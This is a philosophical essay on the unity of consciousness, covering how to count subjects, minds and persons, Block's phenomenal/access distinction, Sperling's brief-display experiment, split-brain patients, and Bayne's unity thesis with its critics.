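# The Unity of Consciousness and How to Count the Subjects in One System

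## Subjects, minds, persons and bodies

The unity of consciousness is the way a person's experiences at one moment seem to belong together. A driver waiting at a red light sees people crossing, hears a song on the radio and feels the warm steering wheel, and she experiences all of this at once, as one scene. People usually assume that each living human body contains exactly one subject of such experiences. Philosophers ask what this unity consists in, whether it can fail, and how many subjects there are when it does.

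Surgeons sometimes cut the nerve fibres between the two halves of a patient's brain, usually to control epilepsy. In the laboratory, such a patient's left hand can pick out an object that she says she never saw. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but has memorized a program, a long list of rules for turning strings of Chinese characters into other strings. By following the rules in his head, he answers written questions as well as a native speaker would, but he understands neither the questions nor his answers. Some of Searle's critics reply that something in him does understand them. In a third case, a smoker wants to quit but also wants a cigarette, so she throws the packet away at night and buys another in the morning.

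We might use the word "two" in all of these cases, though hardly anyone would seriously apply it to the smoker. Yet she is more openly in conflict with herself than the patient is, so conflict alone can't be what makes the patient seem double. Before asking what does, we have to ask what there might be two of.

### What there is to count

Organisms, or living bodies, are the easiest to count. Even their number can be unclear, as with the sponges, lichens and root-connected birch forests mentioned in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson 2025). But human bodies are rarely hard to count, and each of the three cases above plainly involves only one.

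A mind is a system of mental states that act on one another. For example, perceptions correct beliefs, and beliefs and desires together produce decisions. Following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, Francescotti (2017) suggests in *Mental Excess and the Constitution View of Persons* that the number of minds depends partly on the number of brains and partly on how well the mental events are integrated. Integration comes in degrees, so there may be no exact number of minds. A mind in this sense need not be conscious. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, allow that one can at least imagine a "zombie" that functions like a normal human being but has no experience. It would have a mind, but there would be no subject of experience.

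A subject of experience is anything that has conscious experiences or, in the phrase that Thomas Nagel made standard, anything that there is something it is like to be. This definition doesn't require a subject to have a concept of itself. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Ned Block (1995) notes that dogs and monkeys at first treat their own mirror images as strangers, perhaps because they lack any concept of themselves, but he thinks this is no reason to doubt that they feel pain.

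Being a person takes more than being a subject. For Lynne Rudder Baker, a metaphysician who wrote about how persons relate to their bodies, a person is a being that can conceive of itself as itself. *Baker on constitution and the afterlife* (Speaks 2006) gives her example of the thought "I wonder how I'll die", which a frightened animal cannot have even though it can dread a predator. Persons are also the beings whom others hold responsible, and Baker (2008), in *Big-Tent Metaphysics*, refuses to separate the two ideas. She calls it incoherent to suppose that someone other than me could be responsible for my misdeeds. Her opponent Eric Olson holds that we are animals, and that an animal can become a person and later stop being one, just as it can with being a student. He would therefore count persons by counting animals with certain abilities, whereas Baker treats persons as things in their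 own right. The two methods give the same number for nearly everyone alive, so much of the argument depends on unusual cases.

The split-brain patient is such a case, on one reading. Schechter, in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018), argues that each of these patients has two minds, two subjects of experience and two intentional agents, one to each hemisphere. There is still one human animal, and she argues that there is also one person, because of how each of the two subjects thinks of itself. In a blog post of the same title that accompanies the book, she observes that the speaking hemisphere says "I" of whatever either hemisphere has done. It may add that it didn't mean to do it, but it never says that somebody else did. This is decent evidence about the number of persons, if persons are beings who think of themselves in a certain way, but poor evidence about the number of subjects,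 because only one of the two candidates speaks, and it can be wrong about whether the other exists.

The number of persons can differ from the number of organisms. *Problems with a Constitution Account of Persons* discusses a pair of conjoined twins who seem to be one organism and two persons. It also discusses a possible pair with separate brain stems and separate organs below the head but a single shared cerebrum, who might be two organisms and one person.

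When we count subjects, minds, persons and bodies separately, the opening cases raise different questions. Nobody disputes that the smoker is one organism and one person, responsible for the packet she buys, but one can ask whether her mind is coherent enough to be one system. If Searle's critics are right that something in the man understands Chinese, their argument supports a second mind. Whether there is anything it is like to be that mind is a further question, which good answers in Chinese do not settle.

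### Feeling and access

Much of the difficulty in counting subjects comes from the word "conscious", which Block calls a mongrel. He separates two things it covers, one of which is phenomenal consciousness, meaning experience itself, the felt side of a mental state. He concedes that he can't define it without circularity, and that the best anyone can do is point to examples such as seeing, hearing, smelling and having a pain.

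On Block's definition, a state is access-conscious if a representation of its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. These conditions are jointly sufficient, but Block doesn't consider the speech condition necessary, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states. A driver who sees a red light can say so, infer that she must wait, and keep her foot on the brake, so her seeing is access-conscious. There is also something it is like for her to see the light, so her seeing is phenomenally conscious too.

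Phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness normally occur together, but Block gives examples meant to show that they can occur separately. In one, you are deep in conversation and realize at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. Block says that you were phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. The example relies on introspection, as he admits, and a sceptic can answer that you processed the noise only unconsciously before noon, and that memory later constructed an experience of hearing it.

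For the reverse separation, Block starts from blindsight, in which damage to the visual cortex leaves a patient with a blind area in the visual field. Some of these patients say they see nothing there, yet when pressed to guess whether an X or an O was on the screen, they guess correctly. The guess is not access in Block's sense, because the patient cannot reason from the information until he has heard himself guess. So Block imagines a "superblindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself to guess. The knowledge that there is an X pops into his head without any visual experience. His visual state would have accessible content but no feel. Block knows of no actual case and claims only that the idea makes sense.

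If experience can occur without access, a part of the brain that cannot report anything might still be a subject, or part of one, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that no subject is present. Block himself mentions the possibility that each hemisphere is phenomenally conscious on its own, with one of them lacking the machinery to make its states available. Access is also relative to a system, since whether a state is access-conscious depends on what its content can do in the system that contains it. In a split-brain patient, the sight of an object may be available to whatever guides the left hand but not to whatever talks. One therefore has to divide the brain into systems before one can say which states are access-conscious, so facts about access alone do not settle how many subjects there are.

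Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) reject Block's division in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*. They treat phenomenal character and access as two conditions that any conscious state must meet, so they would count a state as unconscious if it had the right sort of character but nothing else in the system could use it. Phillips replies in *In defense of a distinction* (2026) that Block's claim survives the change of wording, since one can still ask whether a state could have a felt character without being available, and a definition can't answer that. Phillips seems right about the logic. The dispute also matters less for counting subjects than it appears to, because Mudrik and colleagues require only a minimal influence on thought or behaviour. A mute hemisphere that steers a hand would meet that requirement.

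### Having an experience, and borrowing one

Inferring subjects from experiences requires the principle, accepted by nearly everybody in these debates, that every experience has a subject. There are no pains that nobody feels. The subject need not know that it is a subject. Block remarks that experiences often come with a certain "me-ishness", as if labelled "state of me", but a creature with no concept of itself could be in pain, and the pain would be its own.

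By this principle, if an experience occurs in a person's body and the person does not have it, something else does, so there is another subject there. Most arguments for a second subject have this form, and they depend mainly on the premise that the person does not have the experience. The person's failure to report the experience does not establish that premise, and neither does their failure to notice it, if Block is right about the drill.

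How much the principle commits one to depends on what a subject is. Schwitzgebel and Nelson use a thin notion, on which a conscious subject is a bundle of experiences, each unified with all the others and with nothing outside the bundle. On that definition, no experience could lack a subject, but Tim Bayne's unity thesis, which holds that a subject's experiences are necessarily unified, also becomes true by definition. If a subject is instead whatever has the experiences, one can sensibly ask whether a single subject could have two separate bundles. This wider notion is better for arguing about unity because it leaves that question open. Schwitzgebel and Nelson don't claim otherwise; they chose the thin notion because it isolates the case in which intuitions against fractional counts are strongest.

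"Having" also needs care, since one thing can have a property because another thing has it. Baker's favourite example is Michelangelo's *David* and the piece of marble it is made of. As Wilson sets out the case in *Persons, Social Agency, and Constitution*, the same marble could have existed in a world without art, where there would have been no statue. So the statue and the marble are two things, though they fill the same space. Baker calls the marble's relation to the statue constitution.

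When one thing constitutes another, each can have properties because of its relation to the other. Baker's *Response to Eric Olson* (2008) roughly defines a thing as having a property nonderivatively if its having it does not depend on its constitution relations, and derivatively if its having it depends on its being constitutionally related to something that has the property nonderivatively. A lump of clay that weighs two thousand pounds would weigh that much if no sculptor had touched it, so the lump has its weight nonderivatively and the statue has it derivatively. The lump, in turn, is beautiful because it constitutes a beautiful statue. A scale shows two thousand pounds, not four thousand, because the lump and the statue share one weight.

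Baker thinks that a person and her body can each have properties derivatively from the other. An ordinary pain belongs to the animal in its own right and to the person derivatively. The pain of expecting to hang in two weeks belongs to the person in her own right, since only a being that can think of its own future could suffer it, and to the animal derivatively. Baker insists that having a property derivatively is really having it, so if Mary's body has a broken leg, Mary really has a broken leg. Some properties, such as being identical with a given thing, can't be had derivatively.

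A thing can have properties derivatively from its parts, as well as from what constitutes it, and this leaves a gap in the argument for second subjects. Suppose one hemisphere of a split-brain patient supports a subject that sees a key. If that subject is only a part of the patient, she doesn't see the key in her own right, but she does see it derivatively, as she has a cut when her hand has one. Someone who concludes that there are two subjects needs the nonderivative sense of "see", while someone who reassures us that the patient sees everything after all may be relying on the derivative one. Similarly, if a second mind in Searle's man understands Chinese, perhaps he understands it too, derivatively.

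It is disputed whether borrowing keeps the number of experiences down. Francescotti imagines surgeons moving a brain into another animal's body while a pain continues without a break. The person is still in pain, but the first animal no longer is. He argues that if the person's having the pain can outlast the animal's having it, the two were distinct all along, and calling one of them derivative doesn't eliminate it. A defender of Baker could reply that the person may borrow the same pain first from one animal and then from the other. That would leave only one pain but still two things in pain, and one may still want to know which of them one is.

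### Older answers, and the question of when

Philosophers worried about who has the experiences long before brain surgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) begins its historical outline with Descartes, who wrote in 1641 that he could distinguish no parts in himself as a thinking thing. Since everything material has parts, he concluded that the mind is not material. Hume's principles left him in 1739 with only "a bundle of different perceptions" and no owner beyond the bundle. In an appendix he admitted that something in this account did not fit, but he did not say what; he may have felt that consciousness seems to be more than a bundle. Kant rejected Descartes's proof but still held that consciousness must be unified. He argued that many experiences can make up one consciousness of a world only if they belong to one self-consciousness that can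 bring them all under the same basic concepts. Brentano held in 1874 that a person's conscious states at a time will, and perhaps must, be unified, which is close to what Bayne now defends. The topic then faded for decades, while behaviourists doubted that there was a mind to study, and returned in the 1960s and 1970s with new commentaries on Kant and essays by Nagel and Derek Parfit on personal identity.

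Parfit was interested in what makes someone the same person from one year to the next, whereas the split-brain patient raises the question of how many subjects are in a body now. Counting the subjects a body has had since birth requires saying when an earlier subject and a later one are the same, and the two counts may differ. *Problems with a Constitution Account of Persons* defends the view that we are essentially self-conscious. On this view, a patient in the last stage of Alzheimer's disease who can no longer reflect on herself at all is not the person who signed the papers about her care. Her body would therefore have had at least two subjects, though never more than one at a time.

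Most of the dispute about the unity of consciousness is about unity at a single time. Bayne and Chalmers set aside unity across time, and the cases of the patient, Searle's man and the smoker with her hand on the packet all concern a single moment. Dissociative identity disorder, in which a person seems to alternate between identities with separate memories, raises questions about unity both across time and at a single time. One can ask whether the identity that speaks on Monday is the one that spoke on Sunday, and whether the Sunday identity is still there on Monday, awake and unable to speak.

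## Phenomenal, access and representational unity

Philosophers who call the consciousness of the driver at the red light unified may mean that all her experiences are hers, that they present one scene, that she can use them together, or that there is something it is like to have them together. These kinds of unity are easy to confuse because she has all of them at once. In unusual cases a subject may have some without the others, and then it matters which kind a philosopher means.

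### Subject, objectual and spatial unity

Two experiences are subject-unified when the same subject has both at the same time. The driver's view of the crossing and her hearing of the song are subject-unified because both are hers. If the unity thesis were about this kind of unity, it would be true by definition, since it would claim only that all the experiences one subject has at one time are had by one subject at one time. Bayne and Chalmers therefore use subject unity only to pick out the experiences the thesis is about, and they look for some other relation that might hold among them.

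Experiences are objectually unified when the subject experiences them as directed at one object. The driver sees the redness and the roundness of the traffic light as features of one thing. The object need not exist, since someone who hallucinates a red book also experiences its colour and shape as belonging together. Two experiences can also have the same object without being objectually unified. If an odd echo makes a car's engine seem to be behind you while you see the car in front, you see and hear one car, but you don't experience the noise as coming from the car you see. The unity thesis would be false if it concerned objectual unity, because at any ordinary moment most pairs of experiences are not unified in this way. The driver, for example, doesn't experience the song and the warmth of the wheel as features of one object.

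Spatial unity joins more experiences. Two experiences have it when they present their objects as parts of one space, as when the driver sees one pedestrian as nearer than another, or hears a siren as farther off than both. But melancholy and thoughts about philosophy don't seem to present anything as located in space, so spatial unity can't be what joins all of a subject's experiences either.

### Representational, access and phenomenal unity

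Authors use "representational unity" in at least two ways. Bayne, in the chapter *The Phenomenal Field* (2010), uses it for any integration among the contents of conscious states, and treats it as a matter of degree. This includes the binding of colours and shapes into objects, the arrangement of objects into scenes, and even the consistency of a person's thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term more narrowly, for states whose contents are integrated so that the subject doesn't have to infer the whole from the parts. The driver, for example, doesn't have to infer that she is seeing people and hearing a song from noting each experience separately.

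The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates integration from consistency. Someone looking at a drawing of an endless staircase, in which each flight seems to climb to the next, takes in a single integrated content, even though what it depicts is impossible. Conflict between a person's beliefs or goals is a separate problem from a failure of integration. Representational unity in the narrower sense can also fail. In integrative agnosia, for example, patients no longer experience objects as coherent wholes, though Bayne sees every reason to suspect that they keep a more basic unity.

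Suppose state A has the content P and state B has the content Q. Bayne and Chalmers call A and B access-unified if and only if the conjunction P∧Q is available for verbal report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour. P and Q must be available together, not just separately, though the subject doesn't have to use the conjunction. For example, someone who sees a book and feels a pain can report both at once, or look in the book for a remedy. If she could arrive at the conjunction only by a further step of reasoning, it might still be available to her, and then she would have access unity without representational unity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines access unity more loosely, as accessibility to the same "consuming systems", meaning the systems that use the contents, such as speech. This definition gives a different result in the most important case.

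Two experiences are phenomenally unified when there is something it is like to have them together, as well as something it is like to have each. The joint experience includes the character of each. Phenomenal unity is less trivial than subject unity. Anyone who is in state A and in state B is in the conjunction of the two, but a conjunction of experiences need not itself be an experience. If one person has a headache and another has an itch, there is nothing it is like to have the pair. Susan Hurley, whom Bayne and Chalmers quote, considers whether one subject could likewise have local experiences with nothing it is like to have them all. Bayne and Chalmers suspect that this is impossible and perhaps incoherent. Philosophers can dispute that, but they cannot dispute that a subject's experiences belong to that subject.

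### Sperling's letters

The best-known argument that access unity and phenomenal unity do not always occur together rests on an experiment about how much people see in a glance. In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, Sperling (1960) showed five subjects cards of letters for a twentieth of a second and asked them to write down the symbols. The fullest cards had twelve symbols, some of them numbers, in three rows of four. Subjects who tried to write down the whole card got 4.3 of the twelve right on average. Observers in earlier, similar experiments had insisted that they saw more than they could remember, and Sperling wanted to test that without overloading anyone's memory.

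So Sperling asked subjects to report only one row, and sounded a high, middle or low tone as the light went off to indicate which. Because subjects didn't know in advance which row they would have to report, each answer was a sample of what was available from the whole card. They got about three of the four symbols in the row. Multiplying by the three rows, he calculated that an average of 9.1 of the twelve symbols had been available. When he delayed the tone by one second, accuracy fell to 38 per cent, or between four and five of the twelve, which is hardly better than when subjects reported the whole card.

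Bayne and Chalmers give the results as 3.3 of the four letters in a row and 4.5 of the twelve in the array. Sperling found an accuracy equivalent to about 3.3 of four, but with a tone just before the flash, when a subject could prepare to look only at the right row. The argument depends on the slightly lower score with a tone after the flash, because only then must all three rows have been available at once. The difference is too small to harm the argument.

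In Sperling's experiment, let P be the content of the top row and Q the content of the middle row. Just after the flash, P is available, since the subject would have reported most of it if the high tone had sounded. Q is available for the same reason. But P∧Q contains eight symbols, more than anyone in the experiment could report. So one subject has two access-conscious states that are not access-unified. Bayne and Chalmers explain this by an access bottleneck, a channel that can pass only a limited amount of information at one time. They admit that the experiment has other interpretations. For example, the subject may have the conjunction internally and lose it in the act of reporting. But the claim that access unity holds necessarily covers every possible subject, so a coherent description of a mind with a bottleneck is enough to refute it, even if Sperling's subjects had none. The failure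 depends on the size of the contents, since a subject could presumably report one letter from the top row along with one from the middle.

Bayne and Chalmers see no reason to think that the subject's experience is disunified as well. The subject may experience each letter in detail, or only a hazy patch where each letter was. Either way, there is something it is like to see the whole array of detailed letters or hazy patches, and this experience includes the experience of each cell. An opponent could insist that each cell looks detailed while the array as a whole looks hazy. Bayne and Chalmers reply that nothing motivates this description, and that even if it is coherent, so is the unified one.

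Some psychologists and philosophers would say that the subject never experiences the array in detail. In *Motivating the Unity Thesis*, Bayne reviews the evidence for this "sparse" view of consciousness. People can tell at a glance how many items are in front of them only up to about four, and they can track only about four moving objects among distractors. In one experiment, more than half the viewers failed to notice that two cowboys on a bench had exchanged heads, even though the experimenter had told them to expect changes. If experience is that sparse, the subject did not experience most of Sperling's letters, and the tone merely selected unconscious information for report.

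Bayne answers that these tasks require more than experience. To notice that the heads have changed places, you have to compare the earlier scene with the later one, and you could see both scenes clearly without comparing them. He adds that the experiments measure how accurately people see, not how much they experience, and mostly test one sense at a time. He doesn't defend a lavish view himself, and describes his own experience as a small focus with a vague surround. But he still thinks the most plausible interpretation of Sperling's results is that people experience the display in detail and a bottleneck limits how much of it they can report.

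Sperling's experiment gives an actual example of phenomenal unity without access unity only on the detailed interpretation. On the sparse view, access unity still fails and the hazy patches may still be phenomenally unified, but the subject never experienced the contents that she can't report together. The weaker claim that a failure of joint access doesn't entail phenomenal disunity requires only that a subject could have a detailed experience without having access to all of it at once, and the sparse view doesn't rule that out.

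A failure of joint access could still be evidence of phenomenal disunity without proving it. Bayne grants that if a subject can't introspect two experiences together, that is some reason to deny that they are phenomenally unified. He thinks the bottleneck explains the failure away in Sperling's case, because the joint content is too large to get through. He says he would change his mind if a subject could not combine two contents that together were smaller than something she could introspect. Split-brain patients seem to be such subjects, since they fail to combine two short words under test.

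### What phenomenal unity consists in

If phenomenal unity is more than joint access, it needs a further explanation. Bayne and Chalmers propose that two experiences are phenomenally unified when a single experience subsumes both. Roughly, experience A subsumes experience B when what it is like to have A and B together is the same as what it is like to have A. For example, the experience of seeing a book while hearing a bird subsumes the experience of seeing the book, because it already includes what seeing the book is like.

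In the chapter *Phenomenal Unity*, Bayne treats subsumption as a relation of part to whole. A person's experiences at one moment are parts of one total experience, nested like Russian dolls. Bayne thinks the whole is more fundamental than its parts, and it need not be built from parts that could exist alone. He identifies a particular experience by its subject, its time and the property that makes it feel as it does. On this scheme, if you watch an ant crawl over your skin and also feel it crawl, you have only one experience of its motion. The scheme also makes it awkward to count subjects by sorting experiences into groups. Each experience's identity depends on whose it is, so one can't say exactly which experiences there are before knowing which subjects there are.

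The part-whole account may also be too weak. If any two things make up a whole, then one person's experience of a smell and another person's experience of a sound are parts of a whole, though nothing unifies them. Bayne must therefore require the whole to be an experience itself, a phenomenal field. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, our grasp of a phenomenal field is very close to our grasp of phenomenal unity, so the explanation may be circular. Masrour, in *Unity Mereology and Connectivity*, finds it unclear why one should prefer Bayne's account to its rivals. Bayne thinks we can find in introspection an experience that encompasses all our others, but Christopher Hill objects that he can't, however hard he tries.

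Barry Dainton starts from a relation between experiences instead of from the whole they form. He holds that experiences are unified because they are co-conscious with one another, and that co-consciousness can't be analyzed in more basic terms. Hill objects that we should accept an unexplained relation only if it explains more than the alternatives do, and that Dainton hasn't shown that co-consciousness does. But Bayne also leaves unexplained what makes a collection of experiences into one experience, so choosing between the two views is partly a matter of choosing which notion to treat as primitive. Dainton's view does raise a further question, though. Because co-consciousness holds between pairs of experiences, we can ask whether A could be co-conscious with B, and B with C, without A being co-conscious with C.

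Bayne and Dainton assume that a unified consciousness contains many experiences. William James denied this. He imagined twelve men, each thinking of one word of a twelve-word sentence, and observed that however tightly you pack them together, nobody is conscious of the sentence. Similarly, he thought that being conscious of the whole alphabet is a twenty-seventh fact, which replaces the twenty-six acts of being conscious of single letters and is not their sum. Bayne replies that James is asking how someone comes to grasp a sentence as a whole, which is a question about representational unity. One can experience twelve words together without experiencing them as a sentence. James's men also differ from an ordinary mind in a simpler way, because they are twelve subjects, while someone who believes in experiential parts can say that one subject has the whole experience and all of its parts.

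Michael Tye has revived the one-experience view. On his view, a winetaster who sees, smells and tastes a wine has one experience, rather than separate visual, olfactory and gustatory experiences that something then joins. We can describe this experience more or less fully, just as we can describe a single act of writing as illegible, as painstaking, or as both. According to Tye, phenomenal unity is a relation between the qualities that the experience represents, such as the redness and the fruity taste, and it holds when they enter into the same content.

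Tye supports this with a regress argument against treating unity as a relation between experiences. Suppose that a relation, R1, unifies five experiences. Tye says that the subject must experience R1, since otherwise having the five experiences unified would feel no different from having them separately. The experience of R1 must then be unified with the other five. That requires a second relation, R2, which the subject must also experience, and so on.

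Bayne rejects the step from "unity makes a difference to what experience is like" to "the subject experiences unity". One can have five experiences separately or together, and having them together is a way of having them, not a sixth experience. Similarly, two piano notes sound different when played at once instead of one after the other, though there is no third note. This seems the right answer, and Tye needs something like it himself, because if the loudness of a sound and the sweetness of a taste enter into one content, that must differ from experiencing them in separate contents, and one could ask whether the subject experiences this difference too.

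Without the regress, it matters less whether a unified consciousness has experiences as parts. Someone who sides with Tye can call the parts "slices" of one experience and ask what makes slices belong together. Bayne also points out that many events contain events of their own kind, as battles contain battles. If you have a headache in the morning and another at night, it is natural to say that you had two headache experiences that day, even if you stayed awake throughout.

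Hill doubts that the unity of consciousness is a single relation. He thinks our judgements of unity respond to several relations, including access unity, representational unity, the binding of features into objects, and competition for the same attention. On his view, experiences count as unified if any of these relations holds, and the relations resemble one another without sharing a nature. This would explain why each analysis in terms of a single relation runs into counterexamples. But Hill argues mainly against particular accounts, such as Bayne's and Tye's, and refuting those wouldn't rule out every general account. His view also has the unwelcome result that different relations could give different counts of subjects. Two experiences might stand in only one of the relations, so a count based on joint attention could differ from one based on joint report.

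### Whether unity feels like anything

Bayne, Dainton and Tye all hold that phenomenal unity makes a difference to what a subject's experience is like. Peebles (2021), in *Phenomenology and the unity of consciousness*, denies this. He agrees that seeing a red square feels different from seeing redness and squareness unconnected, and that seeing two things side by side has a character of its own. But he attributes these differences to objectual and spatial unity within perception, which change what the subject perceives. When he looks at the corner of his office and imagines a lamp there, he finds the look of the corner and the imagined lamp, but no further feeling of their being together. On his view, only access unity unifies such states.

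Sperling's results are the obvious objection, since they seem to involve unity without joint access. Peebles answers by distinguishing having two abilities from being able to use them together. A man in a large room can open the door and can open the window, even if they are too far apart for him to open both at once. Sperling's subject likewise can report the top row and can report the middle row, and both contents are ready for use at the same point in the system, before the bottleneck.

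Peebles saves access unity by loosening its definition. Bayne and Chalmers require that the conjunction of the contents be available, whereas Peebles requires only that both contents be ready at the same point, which is close to the encyclopedia's "same consuming systems". This is a reasonable definition of unity, but it shares a difficulty with access consciousness, because one must divide the brain into systems before applying either.

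Peebles concedes that the two sides have reached an impasse over whether unity has a feel. In *The Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, Masrour (2020) treats views like Peebles's as scepticism about phenomenal unity and rejects them because they conflict with introspection supplemented by reflection. But introspection seems poorly suited to settling this. To find out whether having two experiences together adds anything, you would have to compare it with having the same two apart, and you can't notice both while they are apart. Bayne himself admits that we can't attend to phenomenal unity as such, only to the experiences it joins. His case for it therefore rests less on an observed feeling than on the thought that a list of someone's separate experiences leaves something out.

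### Unity as evidence about the number of subjects

Subject unity cannot help us count subjects, because we have to know that one subject has two experiences before we can know that they are subject-unified. Objectual, spatial and representational unity are informative when present. For example, if something experiences a colour and a shape as features of one object, then a single subject has both experiences. But their absence is very weak evidence of separate subjects, since an ordinary person's hunger and her view of the street are never objectually unified, even though she has both.

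One advantage of access unity is that outsiders can test for it. If a person reports a conjunction without having learned half of it from her own behaviour or from somebody else, some system has both contents. If she can't report the conjunction, the amount of content matters. We expect a single normal subject to fail with eight random letters, but failure with two simple words needs some other explanation.

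Phenomenal unity bears most directly on how many subjects a system contains. If there is something it is like to have two experiences together, some subject has both. But nobody can observe whether another creature's experiences are phenomenally unified, so in practice one has to infer it from access. Someone who concludes that a body contains two subjects because it fails to combine two contents therefore makes two inferences, first from the failure of access to a break in phenomenal unity, and then from that break to a second subject. Bayne and Chalmers resist the first of these inferences. Charles Marks accepted a break in phenomenal unity but denied that it implied a second subject. He thought that a split-brain patient could be one subject with two streams of consciousness.

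## Bayne's unity thesis and its critics

If the unity thesis is true, no split-brain patient could be what Marks thought they were, a single subject with a disunified consciousness. Bayne and Chalmers give several versions of the thesis, some stronger than others. On the pairwise version, any two experiences that a subject has at one time are necessarily phenomenally unified. On the total version, the set of all the subject's experiences at that time is necessarily unified, so a single experience subsumes them all. They call this single experience the subject's total phenomenal state, and it captures what it is like to be that subject at that time.

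The total version entails the pairwise one, but getting from the pairwise version to the total one takes an argument. Suppose a subject sees a book, hears a bird and feels a pain at the same time. By the pairwise version, she has a single experience of seeing the book while hearing the bird. That experience must in turn be unified with the pain, so some experience subsumes all three. Repeating this step covers any finite number of experiences, provided that an experience that subsumes another also subsumes everything the other subsumes. Bayne and Chalmers note that the argument does not obviously extend to infinite sets, but this hardly matters in practice. A critic can refute both versions by finding one subject with two simultaneous experiences that are not unified.

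### What kind of necessity

Bayne and Chalmers suspected in 2003 that no subject could have disunified experiences. In *The Phenomenal Field* (2010), Bayne claims only that we have no good reason to think a human being's stream of consciousness has ever been divided. He denies that unity is a conceptual or metaphysical truth about our experiences, or even that the laws of nature guarantee it. He allows that surgeons might some day divide a stream of consciousness, and that animals of other species might lose their unity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the remaining necessity "biological", treating unified experience as part of the human organism's design.

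In the same chapter Bayne writes that the mechanisms underlying consciousness always generate experiences as parts of one field. Masrour asks how surgery could break so close a connection. One possible answer is that the thesis is a design specification, like the statement in anatomy books that human beings have ten fingers. A baby born with eleven doesn't refute the books, and a patient with two streams of consciousness wouldn't refute the thesis. According to the encyclopedia, Bayne makes exactly this reply about split-brain patients. The reply protects the thesis but makes it much less useful for counting, because we can't use a thesis that allows exceptions to show that a particular unusual patient isn't one of them. Bayne also makes the factual claim that human beings keep a unified consciousness even in the most severe impairments. That claim does apply to such patients, and evidence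 could refute it.

### The argument from introspection

Bayne's positive case, in *Motivating the Unity Thesis*, starts from introspection. He expects that when you attend to your whole state of consciousness, you will judge that all your current experiences are parts of one phenomenal field. He calls this the unity judgement. To reach the thesis, he has to generalize from your experience to other people's, and from moments when you introspect to moments when you don't.

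Bayne thinks that one normal adult is a good guide to the structure of consciousness in the rest, because deep and stable features of our mental architecture fix that structure. His love of Vegemite tells us little about other people's taste, but a substance that poisons him will probably poison them too, because human beings are alike in that respect. Other people can also introspect and report the same unity. He admits that the inference is less secure for infants and for people with brain damage, which matters because many of the disputed cases involve damaged brains.

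Even if the experiences we introspect are unified, those we don't introspect may not be. Bayne calls this the refrigerator light problem. Someone who opens the door to check the light always finds it on, because opening the door switches it on. Introspection might likewise unify experiences that were separate before. Bayne answers that we suspect the door of switching on the light only because we know how refrigerators are built, and we have no comparable reason to suspect that introspection unifies experiences. He guesses that introspection evolved late, on top of older mechanisms for perception and bodily awareness that already unify a creature's experiences.

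Bayne takes more seriously the related objection that unity might depend on abilities that usually accompany introspection, such as working memory or first-person thought. These abilities weaken in conditions such as delirium and dementia, so if unity depends on them, it is most likely to fail where introspection is least able to detect the failure. Bayne thinks this unlikely but calls his view a hunch. He concludes that the unity judgement supports the thesis less and less as we move away from normal waking consciousness.

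Introspection might also miss disunity in an ordinary waking person. Mendelovici (2011), in *Review of Tim Bayne’s The Unity of Consciousness*, points out that she cannot tell by introspection that her experiences and yours are not unified, because she can't find yours at all. If one human animal had two phenomenal fields, the experiences in each might be equally hidden from judgements made in the other. Bayne sets aside experiences wholly cut off from introspection, because he knows of no evidence for them and thinks we should treat them like radical sceptical scenarios. That seems reasonable for healthy people, but less so for a patient whose left hand picks out an object she says she didn't see, since the hand's behaviour is at least some evidence of an experience she can't introspect.

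Susan Hurley's objection would hold even if subjects could introspect every experience they had. She compares one subject who experiences P and Q in a single stream with another who has two streams, each containing an experience of P and an experience of Q. Hurley argues that being either subject would feel the same, so the second would judge her experiences to be unified as confidently as the first. Bayne replies that the second subject is impossible. He identifies an experience by its subject, time and felt character, so the second subject's two experiences of P would be a single experience.

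Mendelovici objects that this account excludes such subjects by fiat. Two identical experiences of a trumpet may make no sense in one field, but it seems a subject with two fields could have one in each. Almost any alleged subject with two streams could have matching experiences in them, so a defender could dismiss nearly every counterexample without looking at the evidence. That should not be possible if the thesis is empirical. Mendelovici suggests distinguishing experiences by their stream instead of their subject, though she sees a risk of circularity if we then define streams in terms of experiences.

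Bayne has a better reply to Hurley, which doesn't depend on how we distinguish experiences. Even if duplicate streams are possible, they threaten the unity judgement only if they are widespread. Roland Puccetti and Joseph Bogen held that they are, because each hemisphere of a normal brain supports its own stream and split-brain surgery merely reveals the two streams already there. Bayne answers that matching areas in the two hemispheres may work together to support one experience. He adds that the disunities of split-brain patients are striking only by contrast with everyone else's unity.

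Hill rejects the unity judgement because he finds no all-encompassing experience in himself, and neither he nor Bayne can check the other's report. Another objection, mentioned in the encyclopedia, is that we should distinguish experiences partly by their objects. An all-encompassing experience would then need an all-encompassing object, and it is hard to see what object could include a song, a backache and a thought about lunch. Bayne can resist this objection because he doesn't distinguish experiences by their objects. But Masrour raises the possibility that working memory limits how much we can introspect at once. If so, perhaps we find several smaller unities and only infer that everything is unified. That inference would be weaker evidence than observing the whole field, which Bayne claims to do.

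In his *Précis of The Unity of Consciousness* (2013), Bayne calls his case for the unity thesis good but "far from decisive". He asks us to treat the thesis as "innocent until proven guilty", and much of his book answers alleged counterexamples.

### What a counterexample must show

In *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, another chapter of the 2010 book, Bayne divides the argument for any counterexample into two steps. A critic must show that a creature has two conscious states, and then that they are not phenomenally unified. Many scientists accept only a subject's reports as evidence of consciousness, but Bayne also accepts intentional action. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained monkeys to press bars according to which image they saw, then presented conflicting images to the two eyes. The monkeys' presses closely resembled human responses. Bayne doubts that the monkeys were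 reporting anything, but he thinks their presses are very good evidence that they were experiencing the images. This standard makes the critic's first step easier, since a system's actions might be evidence that it is conscious even if it cannot speak.

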